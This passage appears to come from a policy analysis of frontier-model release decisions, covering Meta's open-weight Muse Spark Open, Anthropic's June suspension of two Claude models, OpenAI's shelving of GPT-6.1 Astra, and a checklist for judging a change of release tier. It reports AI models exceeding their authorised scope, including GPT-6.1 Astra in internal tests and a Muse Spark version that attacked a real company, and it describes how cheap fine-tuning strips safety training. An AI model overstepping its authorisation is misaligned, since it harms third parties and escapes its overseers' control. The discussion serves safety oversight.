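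Glimmer probably isn't a frontier model under Meta's definition. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 30 billion weights would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach Meta's threshold of 10^26 operations. That is implausibly many for such a small model. Glimmer could still qualify if Meta expected it to match certain earlier models in a dangerous area. This second test matters for distilled models, because they can acquire skills from a larger model with much less computation of their own.

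If Glimmer falls outside the definition, Meta doesn't have to publish a preparedness report on it. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably permits people to use and modify the model as long as they follow its terms. So Meta would have no general legal right to recall Glimmer, even if it could find every copy.

### What Meta opened in October

Muse Spark Open is based on Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta released without its weights in August, about two months before it published the open model. According to PyTorch, Meta gave the open model more safety training to make it harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails".

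Safety training that comes with the weights at least protects against people who don't know how to remove it, which makes it better than Meta's earlier practice with Llama. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* (2024) describes how Meta offered an extra safety layer for those models as an optional download. Meta's own research had found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26 per cent of the time, and Meta expected whoever deployed it to add guardrails. An honest company might add them, but a criminal has no reason to.

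Safety training doesn't protect much against people who retrain the model. Transformer cites a study that removed Llama 2's safety training for $200. Muse Spark Open is much larger, so retraining it would probably cost more, but Meta supplies tools for doing so.

The open model also has the same base model (the result of the main round of training) as Muse Spark 1.3, a later version whose weights Meta hasn't published. People who download Muse Spark Open therefore have much of what Meta used to build 1.3, and with enough further training they might be able to reproduce some of its extra skills. A developer that opens one version of a model should consider what this reveals about closely related versions that are still closed.

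Meta wrote on 15 October that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement didn't include a rating for chemical and biological weapons, but it referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. Meta may have rated the model moderate or lower before safeguards, or rated it high and then decided that the extra safety training reduced the risk enough.

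The second possibility would be much harder to defend. Version 1.1 may already have reached the high threshold in two areas, and extra safety training doesn't normally remove the knowledge behind such a rating. If Muse Spark Open has that knowledge, anyone who removes the model's refusals can use it. Meta also filters dangerous material out of its training data, which would be harder to undo once the weights are public. But the first Muse Spark reached the high rating despite filtering, so Meta would have to show that the filtering for the open model was more effective.

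Meta's announcement doesn't mention tests of fine-tuned copies either. Under version 2 of its framework, Meta would have had to fine-tune the model in cybersecurity before an open release, so it may well have done so in October if the newer framework has the same rule. As of April, Meta hadn't tested malicious retraining of the original Muse Spark in biology. That slightly weakened the case for releasing a closed assistant, but it would seriously weaken the case for publishing the weights.

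Since the spring, Meta had produced a newer model, a new framework and a version with extra safety training. It could also have argued that publishing the weights added little risk, because an unnamed open-weight model had done about as well as Muse Spark on the dangerous chemistry and biology tasks in April. In the announcement, Meta presents only the safety training as a response to the particular risks of open weights. The full report should explain whether that training was decisive or Meta had also lowered its estimate of the danger.

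### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said in October that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie. Muse Wonder fits this description. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* (2026) reports that the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's general index, two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, while the ordinary version scored 52.

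Publishing Muse Spark Open lets people partly reproduce Muse Spark 1.3, but not Muse Wonder. Help Net Security reports that Meta found Muse Wonder Full did better than expected from the trend in the Spark models, and attributed this to a stronger underlying model. People therefore can't expect to match Wonder just by retraining the published Spark weights.

Wang's explanation covers both safety and business. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder and would have to share that market with other hosts if it published the weights. TechCentral.ie also sees a tension between withholding the weights and Mark Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta can reasonably reply that it publishes a strong model while it studies a stronger one, but other companies can use the same argument to justify keeping their best models closed.

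A policy of opening everything except the newest models is also a poor substitute for a risk threshold. It compares Meta's models with one another, but a model's danger depends on what it can do. In two years, Meta's second-best model could be more dangerous than Muse Wonder is now. Meta would then need to keep its two best models closed, even if customers expected the older one to be open.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

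Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the month of their release, because a US government order covered foreign nationals and Anthropic couldn't tell which users they were. The suspension alone doesn't show whether either model had failed a safety test.

Before the government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Mythos came back before Fable even though it lacks Fable's cyber safeguards. The order was about nationality, which Anthropic can check more easily for a list of named organisations than for the general public.

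A developer can be able to withdraw a model from everyone but not from only the people a rule covers. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality quickly, it could have kept the service running for many customers. But it would have had to collect more personal information from all of them, a heavy burden for a rule that might never apply again. The extra work would be smaller for vetted partners, whose identities a developer already checks.

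Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and sees foreign adoption as a good outcome. Meta couldn't have obeyed a similar order for that model, because downloaded copies keep working. This protects users from sudden government decisions, but it is a problem if the government has discovered a real danger.

A developer doesn't always need to repeat every test before restoring access to a suspended model. If the version, safeguards and users are the same, the old assessment should still be adequate unless someone has since found a new weakness. If the developer changed the safeguards or admitted different users, it should test those changes first.

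### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Stopping a model at this stage is much easier than withdrawing it later. Businesses hadn't yet built products on GPT-6.1 Astra, so stopping it didn't break any. OpenAI still lost some revenue from the launch, and customers had to keep using an older model. A company under pressure to announce a new product might have released the model with a warning instead, so the decision is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect a launch.

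Even after shelving the public release, OpenAI would still need to restrict or monitor internal use, because an agent that exceeds its authority could be at least as dangerous on an engineer's computer as in a customer's app. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before any model moved from research to internal deployment.

If OpenAI decides to release the model after all, it should publish what went wrong and how it measured the improvement. Exceeding an authorised scope could mean opening the wrong folder or attacking another company's server, so a lower failure rate would be reassuring only if the serious failures had become rarer too. OpenAI should also run new tests, because training a model on the cases it failed can improve its score without fixing the wider problem.

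### A checklist for outsiders

The table lists eight questions for judging a change of tier from published documents and applies them to Muse Spark Open. The answers come from the October announcements by Meta and PyTorch and from the earlier reports. A missing answer doesn't prove that Meta skipped a test, because the answer may be in the model card or the full report. But before an open release, the public should at least know the model's rating before safeguards, which protections still work after publication, and how dangerous a retrained copy could be.

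| Question | Muse Spark Open in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Which version is changing tier? | Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training; it has the same base model as 1.3 |
| 2. What use did the earlier assessments cover? | Meta AI in April; an API as well from July |
| 3. How dangerous is this version before safeguards? | No rating in the announcement; Meta couldn't rule out "high" for version 1.1 in two areas |
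| 4. Which safeguards still work in the new tier? | Safety training, until someone removes it, and any filtering of the training data |
| 5. Did the testers have as much freedom as the new users will have? | No mention of fine-tuned copies in the announcement |
| 6. Have there been incidents since the last assessment? | Version 1.1 attacked a real company in August; Meta doesn't discuss this in the announcement |
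| 7. Could the public read the evidence before the change? | Meta referred readers to a model card on release day and promised the full report later |
| 8. Can the developer reverse the change? | No |
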